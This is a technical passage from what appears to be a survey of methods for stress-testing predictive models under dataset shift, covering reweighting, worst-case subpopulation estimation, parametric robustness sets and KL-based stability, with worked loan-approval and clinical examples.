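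A formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model's score is β₁X₁ + β₂X₂, where the two inputs follow a joint normal distribution, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have correlation ρ. If the analyst tilts the data to raise the mean of X₁ by 1, the mean of X₂ rises by ρ, so the average score changes by

β₁ + ρβ₂.

If β₁ is zero, the curve for X₁ still has slope ρβ₂. The curve can also be flat even though the model uses X₁, as when β₁ = −1, β₂ = 2 and ρ = 0.5.

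Bachoc and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with known coefficients, one of them zero, and the curves matched the coefficients' signs and order. But they generated the inputs independently, so ρ was zero and this problem could not arise. It can arise on Adult Income, because people with more education may also differ in age, occupation and working hours. The education curves are good evidence of how predictions would change in a better-educated population, but much weaker evidence of how the models use education.

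### Partial dependence, LIME and SHAP

Other explanation methods measure different things. A partial dependence plot sets one input to the same value for every record, leaves the other inputs alone, runs the model again and averages the outputs. For the second lender, setting everyone's debt to "high" or to "low" gives 60% approvals both times, so the plot correctly shows that the model ignores debt. However, the method may need predictions for combinations of inputs that never occur. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, warns that flexible models can give unreliable outputs for such combinations.

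Apley also describes the M plot, which averages the model's output over the records that have a given value. Response curves are closely related to it. A tilt on debt changes how many people have each level of debt, but not the mix of people within each level, so the stressed approval rate is an average of the M plot's values, weighted by the new share of people at each level. The curve therefore shares the M plot's weakness, which Apley compares to the bias in a regression that omits a relevant variable. His alternative, the accumulated local effects plot, takes the records near each value, changes that one input by a small step, and adds up the average changes in output. This avoids both the bias and far-fetched combinations of inputs.

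LIME and SHAP start from a single decision. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complex one near one record. SHAP takes the gap between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs using Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing a payoff. It reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order.

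SHAP's results depend on how it fills in the inputs it has not yet revealed. The marginal version draws them from all the records, while the conditional version uses only records that match the inputs revealed so far. For a refused applicant with high debt and low income, SHAP has to explain a drop of 60 points, from the average approval rate of 60% to zero. The marginal version assigns all 60 points to income. The conditional version assigns 5 of them to debt, because revealing high debt lowers the expected approval rate by 10 points if income is still unknown and by none if it is known, and SHAP averages the two.

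| Method | Question it answers | Answer for debt at the second lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response curve | What happens to approvals if indebted applicants become more common? | They fall, from 60% to 56.7% in the stress above |
| Partial dependence | What if every applicant had the same debt and nothing else changed? | Approvals stay at 60% |
| Accumulated local effects | How does the output change when only debt changes, among applicants like those in the data? | It doesn't |
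| LIME | Which inputs matter near this one applicant? | Debt matters little or not at all |
| Marginal SHAP | How much of this refusal comes from the debt entered into the model? | None |
| Conditional SHAP | How much does knowing the debt change the expected decision? | 5 points of 60 |

Researchers disagree about which version of SHAP to use. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejects the conditional version because it treats correlation as causation, but admits that the marginal version may evaluate impossible people, such as a driver too young for a licence. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes in the conditional version's favour that it can reveal hidden dependencies by spreading credit among correlated inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the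 application. Their view also fits response curves, since a lender planning next year's business needs curves that keep the correlations between inputs, while an applicant asking why they were refused needs curves without them.

Bachoc and colleagues compared their digit maps with LIME and SHAP results averaged over all images of a 7. They found the averages blurrier or harder to interpret, and much slower to compute. But those explanations were designed for single images, so the comparison does not show that reweighting explains the network better.

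A newer comparison has a similar difficulty. Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, use the same scale from −1 to 1 but change the records instead of reweighting them, for instance by adding the same number of years to everyone's age. As with the earlier Wasserstein method, the changed records have no true outcomes, so they cannot draw error curves. On Adult Income, their curve for age peaks in middle age, which they consider more realistic than the curve from reweighting. Weekly hours also have a smaller effect with their method. At least part of that gap is probably due to the same correlation effect, because adding hours to everyone's week leaves their education unchanged, whereas giving more weight to people who work long hours also changes the mix of education levels in the data.

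The two researchers also ranked the inputs of one XGBoost model in several ways. Reweighting put education first, averaged SHAP values put marital status first, and a count of how often the trees used each variable put age first. They take this disagreement as support for their own method, but methods that measure different things need not produce the same ranking.

### Testing whether a model relies on where its data came from

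Reweighting can provide evidence about how a model works if the analyst adds a comparison. A hospital might record most of its healthy patients on one device and most of its sick patients on another. A model trained on those recordings could score well by recognising the device. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in foundation models for heart and brain signals. These are large networks that turn a recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a small classifier can use to make a diagnosis.

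The team leaves the network fixed and trains two classifiers on its embeddings. The exposed classifier learns from data in which source and diagnosis go together. The control classifier learns from the same embeddings, weighted so that source and diagnosis are independent. The team then reweights the held-out records. Each record's weight is proportional to

desired share of its diagnosis and source / observed share of that combination.

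The overall shares of each diagnosis and each source stay fixed, and only the link between them changes. With two sources and two diagnoses, this is the same kind of stress test as changing the correlation between debt and income. The "aligned" population keeps the link found in the exposed classifier's training data, the "independent" population removes it, and the "reversed" population reverses it.

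The team measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it (0.5 is chance). It calculates how much each classifier's AUROC falls from the aligned population to the reversed one, then subtracts the control classifier's fall from the exposed classifier's. It calls the difference excess vulnerability.

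| Network and classifier | Aligned | Independent | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EEG network, exposed | 0.836 | 0.732 | 0.611 |
| EEG network, control | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| ECGFounder, exposed | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.878 |
| ECGFounder, control | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.895 |
| CLEF-Small, exposed | 0.903 | 0.845 | 0.790 |
| CLEF-Small, control | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.831 |

The first two rows come from a test where the team planted the shortcut. An EEG measures the brain's electrical activity relative to a reference electrode, and the team had three versions of each of 185 held-out recordings, each with a different reference. It trained the exposed classifier on data in which one version was correlated with abnormal diagnoses. The excess vulnerability was 0.225, and 0.197 for networks trained with a different objective. For one normal recording, an exposed classifier gave a 76% probability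 of abnormality in one version and 14% and 19% in the other two, while the control classifier stayed between 32% and 36%.

The other rows use 8,888 heart recordings (ECGs) from two devices in a public collection, with 82% of recordings normal on one device and 29% on the other. The excess vulnerability was 0.023 for ECGFounder and 0.060 for CLEF-Small. A response curve alone would overstate ECGFounder's vulnerability. Its exposed classifier loses 0.065 between the aligned and reversed populations, but the control also loses 0.041, so only about a third of the fall is excess. For another pair of devices, where the device had almost no link to diagnosis, the excess was 0.00007, which suggests that reweighting alone does not create the effect.

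The team also tries to remove the shortcut by deleting the part of the embedding that best identifies the source. In the EEG test, this brought the excess vulnerability to almost zero with no measurable loss of performance. For ECGFounder, it removed 91% of the excess and lowered AUROC by 0.004. For CLEF-Small, it removed 63% but lowered AUROC by 0.039, so the team rejected the fix for far exceeding the 0.01 limit they had set in advance.

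Being able to identify the device from an embedding is poor evidence that a classifier relies on the device. The device was easier to identify from ECGFounder's embeddings than from CLEF-Small's, yet CLEF-Small's exposed classifier was more vulnerable. To build a control for this test, the team needs the embeddings and training data, not just the stored decisions that are enough for a response curve.

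Correlated variables also limit what we can conclude from the heart results. The hospital used the two devices at different times and on different patients. A classifier given only age, sex and recording year had an excess vulnerability of 0.061, so Mussabayeva and colleagues don't attribute the effect to the hardware. The EEG test avoids this problem because every patient appears in all three versions.

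## Finding the group on which the model does worst

In each stress test so far, the analyst chose what to change. This works if the analyst suspects the right thing. A lender worried about debt will test higher debts, and may never notice that its model does badly on, say, young applicants with irregular incomes. The analyst can instead specify only how large the group must be, and have a computer search for the group of that size with the highest average loss. Statisticians call this group the worst-case subpopulation.

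In the loan data, the half of applicants on which the model does worst, grouped by debt band, is bands 1 and 2. The model makes 9 mistakes on these 50 people, an error rate of 18%. The fifth on which it does worst is band 2, where its error rate is 30%.

Moving to the worst half doubles the weight of everyone in bands 1 and 2 and gives band 0 a weight of zero. So if a stress gives everyone in a band the same weight, and no weight exceeds 2, the error rate can't rise above 18%. Doubling band 2 is one such stress, and it gave 15.75%.

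### Expected loss instead of individual mistakes

The lender could skip the debt bands and pick the worst twenty applicants one by one. That group would contain all 11 wrong decisions and 9 right ones, for an error rate of 55%. This adds nothing to the 11% that the lender already knew, because any model with 11 mistakes per hundred would get the same result, wherever the mistakes fall. The lender will also never meet such a group. Nobody can tell on the day of application which people the model will misjudge, so no recession or advertising campaign could bring in more of them specifically.

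The search should therefore select people by their characteristics. The analyst picks a set of variables Z, such as the debt band, and replaces each applicant's own loss with the expected loss given Z, written μ(Z), which is the average loss of everyone with the same Z. In band 2, μ is 30% for all twenty applicants, including the fourteen on whom the model was right. If the mistakes were spread evenly, μ would be 11% in every band, and the worst fifth would have the same average loss as the whole group.

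The group found depends on which variables Z contains. Adding variables can raise the worst-case loss but never lower it, and if Z contains every input and the outcome, the search goes back to picking individual mistakes. Leaving variables out risks missing a group on which the model does badly. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits of clinical risk models, lists three possible explanations when an audit finds no disparity: there is none, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything.

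### The worst case as a formula

Let α be the smallest share of the population that the group may have. The worst-case risk is the highest value of

(1/n) × Σ wᵢ μ(Zᵢ)

over all weights w that depend only on Z, average 1, and lie between 0 and 1/α. With α at 0.2, for example, no applicant may count as more than five. Exponential tilting keeps the KL divergence small, which restrains the weights on average. Here the limit applies to each weight separately, and the population can move much further. Putting everyone in band 2 has a divergence of ln 5, or 1.61, compared with 0.105 for doubling that band.

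A computer doesn't have to try every group, because a much smaller problem, the dual, has the same answer:

worst-case risk = minimum over η of { η + (1/α) × average of max(μ(Z) − η, 0) }.

The unknown η (eta) is a single cut-off for expected loss. The worst 40% of the lender's applicants are the 20 people in band 2 and, in effect, 20 of the 30 in band 1, with 6 + 2 = 8 mistakes, or 20%. The dual gives the same figure with a cut-off of 10%. Expected loss in band 2 exceeds that cut-off by 20 points, and no other band exceeds it, so the average excess over all applicants is 4 points. Dividing by 0.4 gives 10 points, and adding the cut-off gives 20%. A cut-off of 4% gives a higher result, 21.5%, and a cut-off of 30% gives 30%. The best cut-off is 10% because that is the expected loss at the edge of the group.

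This quantity resembles the conditional value-at-risk used in finance, but it averages the highest expected losses instead of the highest losses. Before 2021, researchers in distributionally robust optimisation had mostly used such worst cases to train models. The work described next uses them to evaluate an existing model.

### Immutable and mutable variables

Searching for the worst group over all the inputs at once may not isolate the shift of interest. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) examines how a diagnostic model would perform if doctors ordered laboratory tests differently for the same patients. When all the inputs could shift, the worst group had a very different age distribution from the original patients, so its results mixed the effect of age with the effect of test orders.

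The method divides the variables into three sets. Immutable variables keep their original distribution. The distribution of the mutable variables given the immutable ones may change. The remaining variables depend on the other two sets in the same way as before.

The second lender, who sorts applicants by debt and income, can show the difference. Suppose its error rates are as follows.

| Applicants | Share | Error rate |
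| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 40% | 5% |
| High debt only | 20% | 10% |
| Low income only | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 40% |

The overall error rate is 16%. If both income and debt can shift, the worst half has an error rate of 26%, but 80% of its members have low incomes, up from 40% overall. If income is immutable, the worst half must include half of the people with low incomes and half of the others. It then consists of everyone with both low income and high debt, everyone with high debt only, and ten people with neither, and its error rate is 21%. The share with low incomes is still 40%, while the share with high debt has doubled to 80%. The lender should use the 21% if it expects people to borrow more at any given income, and the 26% if it also expects more customers with low incomes.

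In the formula, the weights must now average 1 within each value of the immutable variables. The cut-off η becomes a function of these variables, for instance with one value for low incomes and another for the rest.

The shift also has a causal meaning if the immutable variables include everything that influences both the test order and what follows from it. The reweighted data then show what would happen if a hospital changed its ordering policy. If some of these variables are missing, the patients who get more weight may differ in ways that the policy would not change.

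### Estimating the worst case from many variables

With three debt bands, the analyst can work out the average loss in each band directly. With 17 measurements per patient, hardly any two patients are alike, so there is no group to average over. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead fit two models, using a procedure called cross-fitting:

1. Split the test records into several parts and set one part aside.
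2. On the other parts, train a model μ̂ to predict the decision model's loss from the mutable and immutable variables.
3. On the same records, fit the cut-off η̂, which a share α of patients with the same immutable variables should exceed.
4. In the part set aside, put a record in the worst group if μ̂ is above η̂.
5. Repeat for every part, and average the following quantity over all records, with h equal to 1 inside the worst group and 0 outside it:

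η̂ + (1/α) × max(μ̂ − η̂, 0) + (1/α) × h × (loss − μ̂).

With cross-fitting, the model that predicts whether a patient is in the worst group is fitted without that patient's own loss. Otherwise, a flexible model could memorise individual mistakes, and the estimate would move towards a meaningless figure like the lender's 55%.

The first two terms are the dual formula with fitted values in it, and the third corrects for errors in μ̂. Suppose the lender's fitted model smooths over the jump in band 2 and predicts a 20% error rate there instead of 30%. It still correctly ranks band 2 as worst, but the first two terms give a worst-fifth error rate of 20%. The correction adds the average gap between actual and predicted losses in that group, 10 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 30%. For records in the worst group, μ̂ cancels out of the sum, so the predictions only determine which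 records are in the group, and its error rate is calculated from the actual losses.

Subbaswamy and colleagues call this estimator debiased. According to their theorem, its error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, even if the errors in μ̂ and η̂ shrink more slowly, at a rate slightly faster than the cube root. They warn that a fitted model can smooth away a small region of high loss, which makes the estimate too low. Ties are also a problem. When many records share the same expected loss, as in the debt bands, the cut-off falls among them, so they add a little random noise to μ̂ to break the ties.

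Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) dispute the theorem in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, arguing that the estimator is not debiased and that the theorem's proof contains errors. The 2021 version inserts a cut-off fitted on other records, and they say that errors in this cut-off need a separate correction. Their version instead recomputes η by minimising the dual formula on the records set aside. The objection may matter more for the proof than for the estimates. If expected losses vary smoothly, the dual formula is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the cut-off has a much smaller effect on the result.

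### The sepsis experiment

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried their method on models for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, Hospital A, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis. They set aside 10,000 patients for the evaluation, and treated demographics and disease status as immutable and test orders as mutable.

Hospital A ordered the laboratory test for 11% of patients. A second hospital in the same network, Hospital B, had similar patients but ordered it for 23%. When the worst group was set to make up 39% of the Hospital A data, its ordering rate was also 23%. The model's accuracy at Hospital B was about equal to its estimated accuracy in that group, and well within the 95% confidence interval.

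This supports the method, but it is one comparison within one hospital network, and the team used Hospital B's ordering rate to choose the share. The theory predicts only that the model should do no worse at Hospital B than in the worst case. The close match means that the real change in ordering was nearly as harmful as the worst one of that size. Accuracy can also be high for a poor model when the disease is rare, since a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right about 98% of the time.

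The search also showed that a second model, trained to withstand changes in test ordering, did significantly better than the first when the worst group made up 10% of patients or less. As the group got smaller, the link between having sepsis and getting a test weakened, which suggests that the first model would do worse in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. However, even doubling the ordering rate reduced its accuracy only slightly, and at every group size it did better than qSOFA, a simple warning score already in use.

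### Errors that don't grow with the number of variables

Worst-case estimates usually need far more data as the number of variables in Z grows. For methods that train a model against worst-case subpopulations, Li and colleagues cite an error that shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of records and d the number of variables. With ten variables, halving that error would take 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many records.

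Evaluating a fixed model is easier. For bounded losses, Li and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't contain d. With high probability, the error is at most 2/α times the sum of three terms:

- the square root of the extra squared error that the fitted loss predictor makes on held-out records, compared with the best predictor of its type
- the distance between that best predictor and the true expected loss
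- a term that shrinks with the fourth root of n.

More variables can still increase the first two terms if they make the loss harder to predict. But large neural networks often predict well from thousands of inputs, and the bound then remains useful when one based on the number of variables would be useless. The last term shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of records, so halving it takes 16 times as many records.

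*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that, with any method, estimating the average over the worst share α can require about 1/α times as much data as estimating an ordinary average. For a 5% group, that is twenty times as much.

Li and colleagues applied their method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between patients. They used data on 4,788 patients to test four models that predicted the dose from genetic, demographic and clinical information. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose, and Z contained all the inputs. In the 5% of patients for whom the models did worst, the loss was up to six times the average. They chose 5% because it was the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

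The simplest model, linear regression, did about as well as the others even in the worst 5%, so a hospital would lose little by choosing it. All four models deteriorated, and the right dose may be harder to predict for some patients, so the sixfold loss doesn't show that a better model is possible.

### Describing the worst group

The search returns a list of patients with high expected losses, which is hard to turn into a warning for doctors. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) adds a step that describes these patients in short rules. Its framework, AFISP, trains a second model to tell the worst group from everyone else, using conditions such as "sepsis and anaemia", and keeps the rules that pick out patients on whom the deployed model performs significantly poorly.

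They tested AFISP on a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, using data from 60,998 hospital stays. Z contained 91 features, including more than 80 illnesses. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%. In the worst 10%, it fell below 0.944, the AUROC of a simpler model used as the minimum standard. AFISP used this worst 10% to derive 13 named subgroups. The lowest AUROC among them was 0.81, for 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the subgroups combined several features, so checking one feature at a time would have missed them.

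An older program, Slice Finder, instead checks every combination of one or two features. It tried 34,716 combinations and flagged 748, including all 13 from AFISP. In simulations with one planted weak subgroup, Slice Finder found it 95% of the time and AFISP 83%, though the difference was not statistically significant. AFISP produces a shorter list and runs much faster when there are thousands of features. Slice Finder also has to divide continuous variables such as age into ranges first. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) offers a search that doesn't need this step.

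An auditor can test whether a model meets a standard in every subgroup above a minimum size without identifying the worst one. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents such a test, which lets the auditor decide during the audit which cases to examine next.

### Parametric robustness sets

A worst case can be so extreme that no hospital would see it. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows this with a simulated version of the test-ordering problem. Half of the patients are sick, and doctors order a test for 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. The model uses both whether a doctor ordered the test and the test result. Its accuracy is 75%.

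If disease status is immutable and test orders are mutable, the worst 20% must contain a fifth of the healthy patients and a fifth of the sick. Because 27% of the healthy patients were tested and 27% of the sick were not, the search can pick a group in which every healthy patient was tested and no sick patient was. The same happens for any share below 27%. Accuracy falls to 16%, but no doctor would order tests this way.

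Thams and colleagues instead let the analyst describe the change with a few adjustable numbers. In their example, the log-odds of a test, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, change by

δ₀ + δ₁Y,

where Y is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. The number δ₀ (delta) raises or lowers testing for everyone, and δ₁ adds a further change for the sick. A parametric robustness set consists of all the populations that the allowed values of δ can produce. The resulting weights are exponential tilts of the test order, applied separately to the sick and the healthy.

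The analyst can then tighten the limits until the worst case looks plausible to a doctor.

| Limits on the change | Worst case | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Every healthy patient tested, no sick ones | 16% |
| δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Nobody tested | 50% |
| δ₁ = 0, overall testing falls by at most 20 points | Fewer tests for both groups | 69% |

The 50% in the second row makes sense because the model predicts that untested patients are healthy, which is true of half of them. By the last row, most of the apparent danger has gone. The table also shows how much the answer depends on the analyst's judgement. Thams and colleagues warn that an analyst who wrongly rules out a change will get a reassuring number. They consider the two approaches complementary.

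### A quadratic shortcut for the search

With many adjustable numbers, finding the worst δ is difficult, because the reweighted loss can have many separate peaks. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues replace it with a quadratic approximation:

stressed loss ≈ original loss + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here δ is a list of numbers, g contains the slopes of the loss at δ = 0, and H contains its curvatures. When the shift changes the log-odds of a single variable W by the same amount for everyone, g is the covariance of the loss with W, and H is the covariance of the loss with the squared distance of W from its mean. If the shift is conditional on other variables, so are the covariances. We can estimate both g and H from the original sample without reweighting.

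In the first lender's data, let W be 1 for applicants in band 2 and 0 for the rest. Then g = 0.038 and H = 0.0228. Doubling band 2 from 20% to 40% means raising the log-odds by 0.981, so the approximate error rate is

0.11 + 0.038 × 0.981 + ½ × 0.0228 × 0.981² = 0.158,

or 15.8%, very close to the exact 15.75%. For a much larger shift, to 80% in band 2, the approximation gives 30.3%. The exact figure is 25.25%, and no mix of debt bands can exceed 30%. Thams and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of error. It grows with the square of δ and with how much the covariance behind H changes between the original population and the stressed one.

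Specialised algorithms can quickly find the highest point of the quadratic within a limit on the overall size of δ. One experiment compared this method with a direct search over reweighted losses, using a model that classified gender in computer-generated faces. The shifts involved 31 numbers, such as the log-odds of baldness among older women. Over 100 simulated test sets, the quadratic method took 0.01 seconds and found shifts that lowered the true accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. The direct search took 2.14 seconds and found milder shifts, which lowered the true accuracy to 88.9%.

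The direct search also estimated accuracy under its chosen shifts at 82.1%, almost seven points too low. Reweighting was about as accurate as the quadratic method when both evaluated the shifts that the quadratic method had chosen, so the weights alone don't explain the error. Thams and colleagues suggest that the search overfits, because looking for the lowest estimated accuracy tends to lead to shifts where the estimate is low by chance. An analyst who reports a worst case should therefore re-estimate it on records not used in the search.

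### PiML's four tests

Banks can run simpler searches with PiML. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that several financial institutions had adopted it by the end of 2023. PiML's four resilience tests select the following records.

| Test | Records selected | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst sample | Those with the largest prediction errors | Selects individual mistakes |
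| Hard sample | Those that a separate model ranks as hard to predict | May miss weaknesses specific to the tested model |
| Outer sample | Those furthest from the average training record | Ignores the loss |
| Worst cluster | The cluster of similar records with the poorest performance | Doesn't fix the group's size |

The worst-sample test, which is the default, has the same flaw as the lender's 55%. It reports poor performance by construction, so any model with some errors will appear fragile. It is more useful for finding what the badly predicted records have in common. PiML demonstrates this on credit data from Taiwan by comparing the worst 30% of records with the rest. The variable that differs most is Pay_1, a customer's recent repayment status, with a population stability index of about 0.55. This index is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For comparison, doubling band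 2 would give an index of about 0.2.

The hard-sample test comes closer to selecting records by expected loss. PiML trains one XGBoost model on the training data, labels the 30% of test records that this model predicts worst, and trains a second XGBoost model to recognise them from their features. Records with a high predicted chance of being in that 30% count as hard. The selection is the same for every model under test, so comparisons are fair, but the test may miss a weakness that only one model has.

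In the Taiwan data, when the hard samples make up less than 40% of the test set, accuracy on them is around 50%, which is comparable to random guessing according to PiML. This figure may overstate how badly the model does, because the second XGBoost model ranks the records it was trained on and can partly memorise which ones the first model got wrong. Cross-fitting would prevent this.

The outer-sample test assumes that records far from the average are harder for the model. For the lender, the average debt band is 0.7, so band 2 is the furthest from it, followed by band 0. The outer half is therefore band 2 plus 30 people from band 0. The model's error rate on this half is 14.4%, compared with 18% on the true worst half. In the Taiwan data, performance on outer samples goes up and down as the sample grows, as one would expect if distance from the average and difficulty are only loosely related.

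The worst-cluster test groups the training records by similarity into up to ten clusters and reports the one with the poorest test performance. Its clusters are groups that could plausibly become more common. However, the clustering doesn't use the loss, so it can split a group on which the model does badly across two clusters. A small cluster can also rank worst by chance.

For the first three tests, the analyst can name one immutable feature, such as age. PiML then divides the records into equal-sized bins by that feature and selects the worst records within each bin. This is a simple, single-variable version of the 2021 method.

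### When no reweighting through the prediction matters

A search is unnecessary if the result would be the same for every group. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, October 2026) gives an exact condition for this when the weights depend only on the model's prediction. Such weights represent, for example, a market with more of the houses for which a pricing model predicts high prices.

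Their result concerns squared error. Let σ²(t) be the mean squared error among all records with the prediction t. After reweighting, the overall error is the average of σ²(t) weighted by the new mix of predictions, so it stays the same under every such reweighting exactly when σ²(t) is the same for every t. For example, if cheap and expensive houses each make up half of the market, with mean squared errors of 100 and 300, the overall error of 200 can rise to 300 if the market shifts entirely to expensive houses, whereas it would stay at 200 under any mix if both groups had an error of 200.

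An analyst can check the condition without trying every possible set of weights. For each threshold s, it is enough to compare the mean squared error among records with predictions up to s to the mean squared error among all records. Yang and colleagues add up the squared differences, giving more influence to thresholds where predictions are common, and derive a statistical test from the total. The test requires that the model was built without the test records, which is normally true of a decision model under evaluation.

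Passing the test protects against only one family of shifts. Two groups of people could receive the same predictions but have very different errors. A shift from one group to the other would then change the overall error even if σ² were constant. The condition also offers no protection if outcomes change for people with the same inputs.

Models that predict probabilities will usually fail this condition. If a lender's default predictions are well calibrated, so that 5% of people with a predicted risk of 5% default, the mean squared error at a predicted risk p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.25 at 50%. A calibrated model with a wide range of predictions therefore can't meet the condition, and its squared error will rise when borderline applicants replace safe ones.

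## Finding the smallest shift that breaks the model

A lender may not know how much its applicants will change, but it usually knows what error rate it can tolerate. Suppose it would withdraw its model if the error rate rose from 11% to 20%. The analyst can then look for the smallest shift in the applicant population that raises the error rate to 20%. The size of that shift, measured by KL divergence, is the model's stability at that limit. High stability means only a large shift could raise the error rate to the limit.

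Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, fix a maximum KL divergence from the data, called the radius, and look for the worst average loss among all populations within it. This reverses the search for the smallest divergence that produces a given loss. Breuer and Csiszár admit that the radius has to be "chosen by hand", and most analysts would find it easier to name an intolerable error rate than to choose a radius.

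### One inequality for both problems

For any reweighted population and any positive number ξ,

ξ × average loss in the new population ≤ KL divergence + ln A(ξ),

where A(ξ) is the average of exp(ξ × loss) over the original records. The right side minus the left is itself a KL divergence, that of the new population from the one with weights exp(ξ × loss) / A(ξ). A divergence is never negative, so the inequality always holds, and the two sides are equal only if the new population has exactly those weights.

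If the analyst fixes the loss at a limit y, every ξ gives a lower bound on the divergence. The highest of these bounds is the stability:

stability = maximum over ξ of { ξy − ln A(ξ) }.

If the analyst fixes the radius at k, the same inequality limits the loss:

worst loss = minimum over ξ of { (k + ln A(ξ)) / ξ }.

In both cases the solution is an exponential tilt, but on the loss instead of on an input such as debt.

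Suppose that only the share of the lender's applicants in each debt band can change, so each applicant's loss is the error rate of their band, which is 4%, 10% or 30%. The best ξ for a 20% limit is 7.075, where ln A(ξ) is 1.079. The stability is 7.075 × 0.20 − 1.079 = 0.336. Conversely, the worst error rate within a radius of 0.336 is (0.336 + 1.079) / 7.075, or 20%. Doubling the number of people in band 2 gave a divergence of 0.105 and an error rate of 15.75%. The worst error rate within that radius is 15.9%, so doubling band 2 was almost the most harmful shift of its size.

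Beyond a certain point, neither problem gives a useful answer. Increasing the radius past 1.61, where everyone is in band 2, makes no difference, and a lender looking for the smallest shift to a 35% error rate will find none. If losses are unbounded, the worst loss can be infinite at any radius, however small. Breuer and Csiszár prove that this happens when very large losses are common enough to make A(ξ) infinite for every positive ξ. The stability is then zero at every limit.

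### What the analyst allows to shift

The figure of 0.336 applies only if the error rate within each band stays the same. If the analyst instead reweights each record according to its own loss, a divergence of only 0.034 is enough to raise the error rate to 20%. Each of the 11 wrong decisions then gets a weight of 1.82 and each of the 89 right ones a weight of 0.90.

| | Original | Only band shares change | Any record can change weight |
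| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.336 | 0.034 |
| Shares of bands 0, 1, 2 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 22.5%, 20.7%, 56.8% | 46.8%, 29.7%, 23.5% |
| Error rates in bands 0, 1, 2 | 4%, 10%, 30% | 4%, 10%, 30% | 7.8%, 18.4%, 46.4% |
| Approval rate | 67% | 44% | 64% |

The last column shows mostly a conditional shift, because the mix of debts hardly changes but the model makes more mistakes in every band. So the model is about ten times closer to the limit in KL divergence if outcomes can change as well as the mix of applicants.

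However, like the 55% error rate among the worst twenty applicants, the 0.034 doesn't depend on where the mistakes fall, so a lender can't use it to choose between two models with the same overall error rate, but can use the band-only figure. If a rival model also had an 11% error rate overall, and the same rate in every band, no change in the mix of debts could raise its error rate, and its band-only stability would be infinite. A stability figure therefore can't be interpreted without a list of the variables that may shift.

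### Why rare, large losses are hard to handle

In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) developed the statistical theory of this measure, which they credit partly to the Toulouse group. They compare it to the argument that smoking causes lung cancer, which researchers found credible because a hidden factor would have needed an unrealistically strong influence to explain the link away.

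To estimate stability, the analyst puts the observed losses into the formula and searches for one number, ξ. This is quick, but the average of exp(ξ × loss) can depend heavily on a few extreme records. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the limit on the mean loss is 4. In the closest population that reaches the limit, losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4. The largest loss in a sample of 1,000 observed records is typically around 7, but about 18% of losses in the shifted population are higher than that, so the data contain almost no information about them.

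Namkoong and colleagues prove how much this matters when the probability of a loss above t falls roughly as exp(−σt). For a limit y, the error of the best possible estimator shrinks with the number of records n as

n^(−1/2) or n^(−α/(σy)), whichever is slower,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here α, a number between a half and 1, describes the shape of the distribution, and is close to 1 for losses that are nearly exponential. With a mean loss of about 1, the estimate improves at the usual rate up to a limit of about 2. At a limit of 4, the error shrinks only with the fourth root of n, so halving it takes about 16 times as many records instead of four. Bounded losses, such as 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one, keep the usual rate.

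### Choosing a model by its stability

Namkoong and colleagues tested the measure on a decision an analyst could have faced in 2015. The task was to predict whether a low-income person had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks, using 396 variables from a US health survey. Three models had almost the same error rate on 2015 data. In the first version of the paper, the researchers let the distribution of about ten variables shift, including health, working hours and the number of home visits by health professionals, and set the limit at a 44% error rate.

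| Model | Error rate in 2015 | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.97 |

An analyst who looked only at the error rates would have picked LightGBM. Its accuracy fell sharply in the surveys from 2016 to 2018, while the accuracy of the other two models held steady. LightGBM had relied too much on home visits, a variable whose distribution changed a lot.

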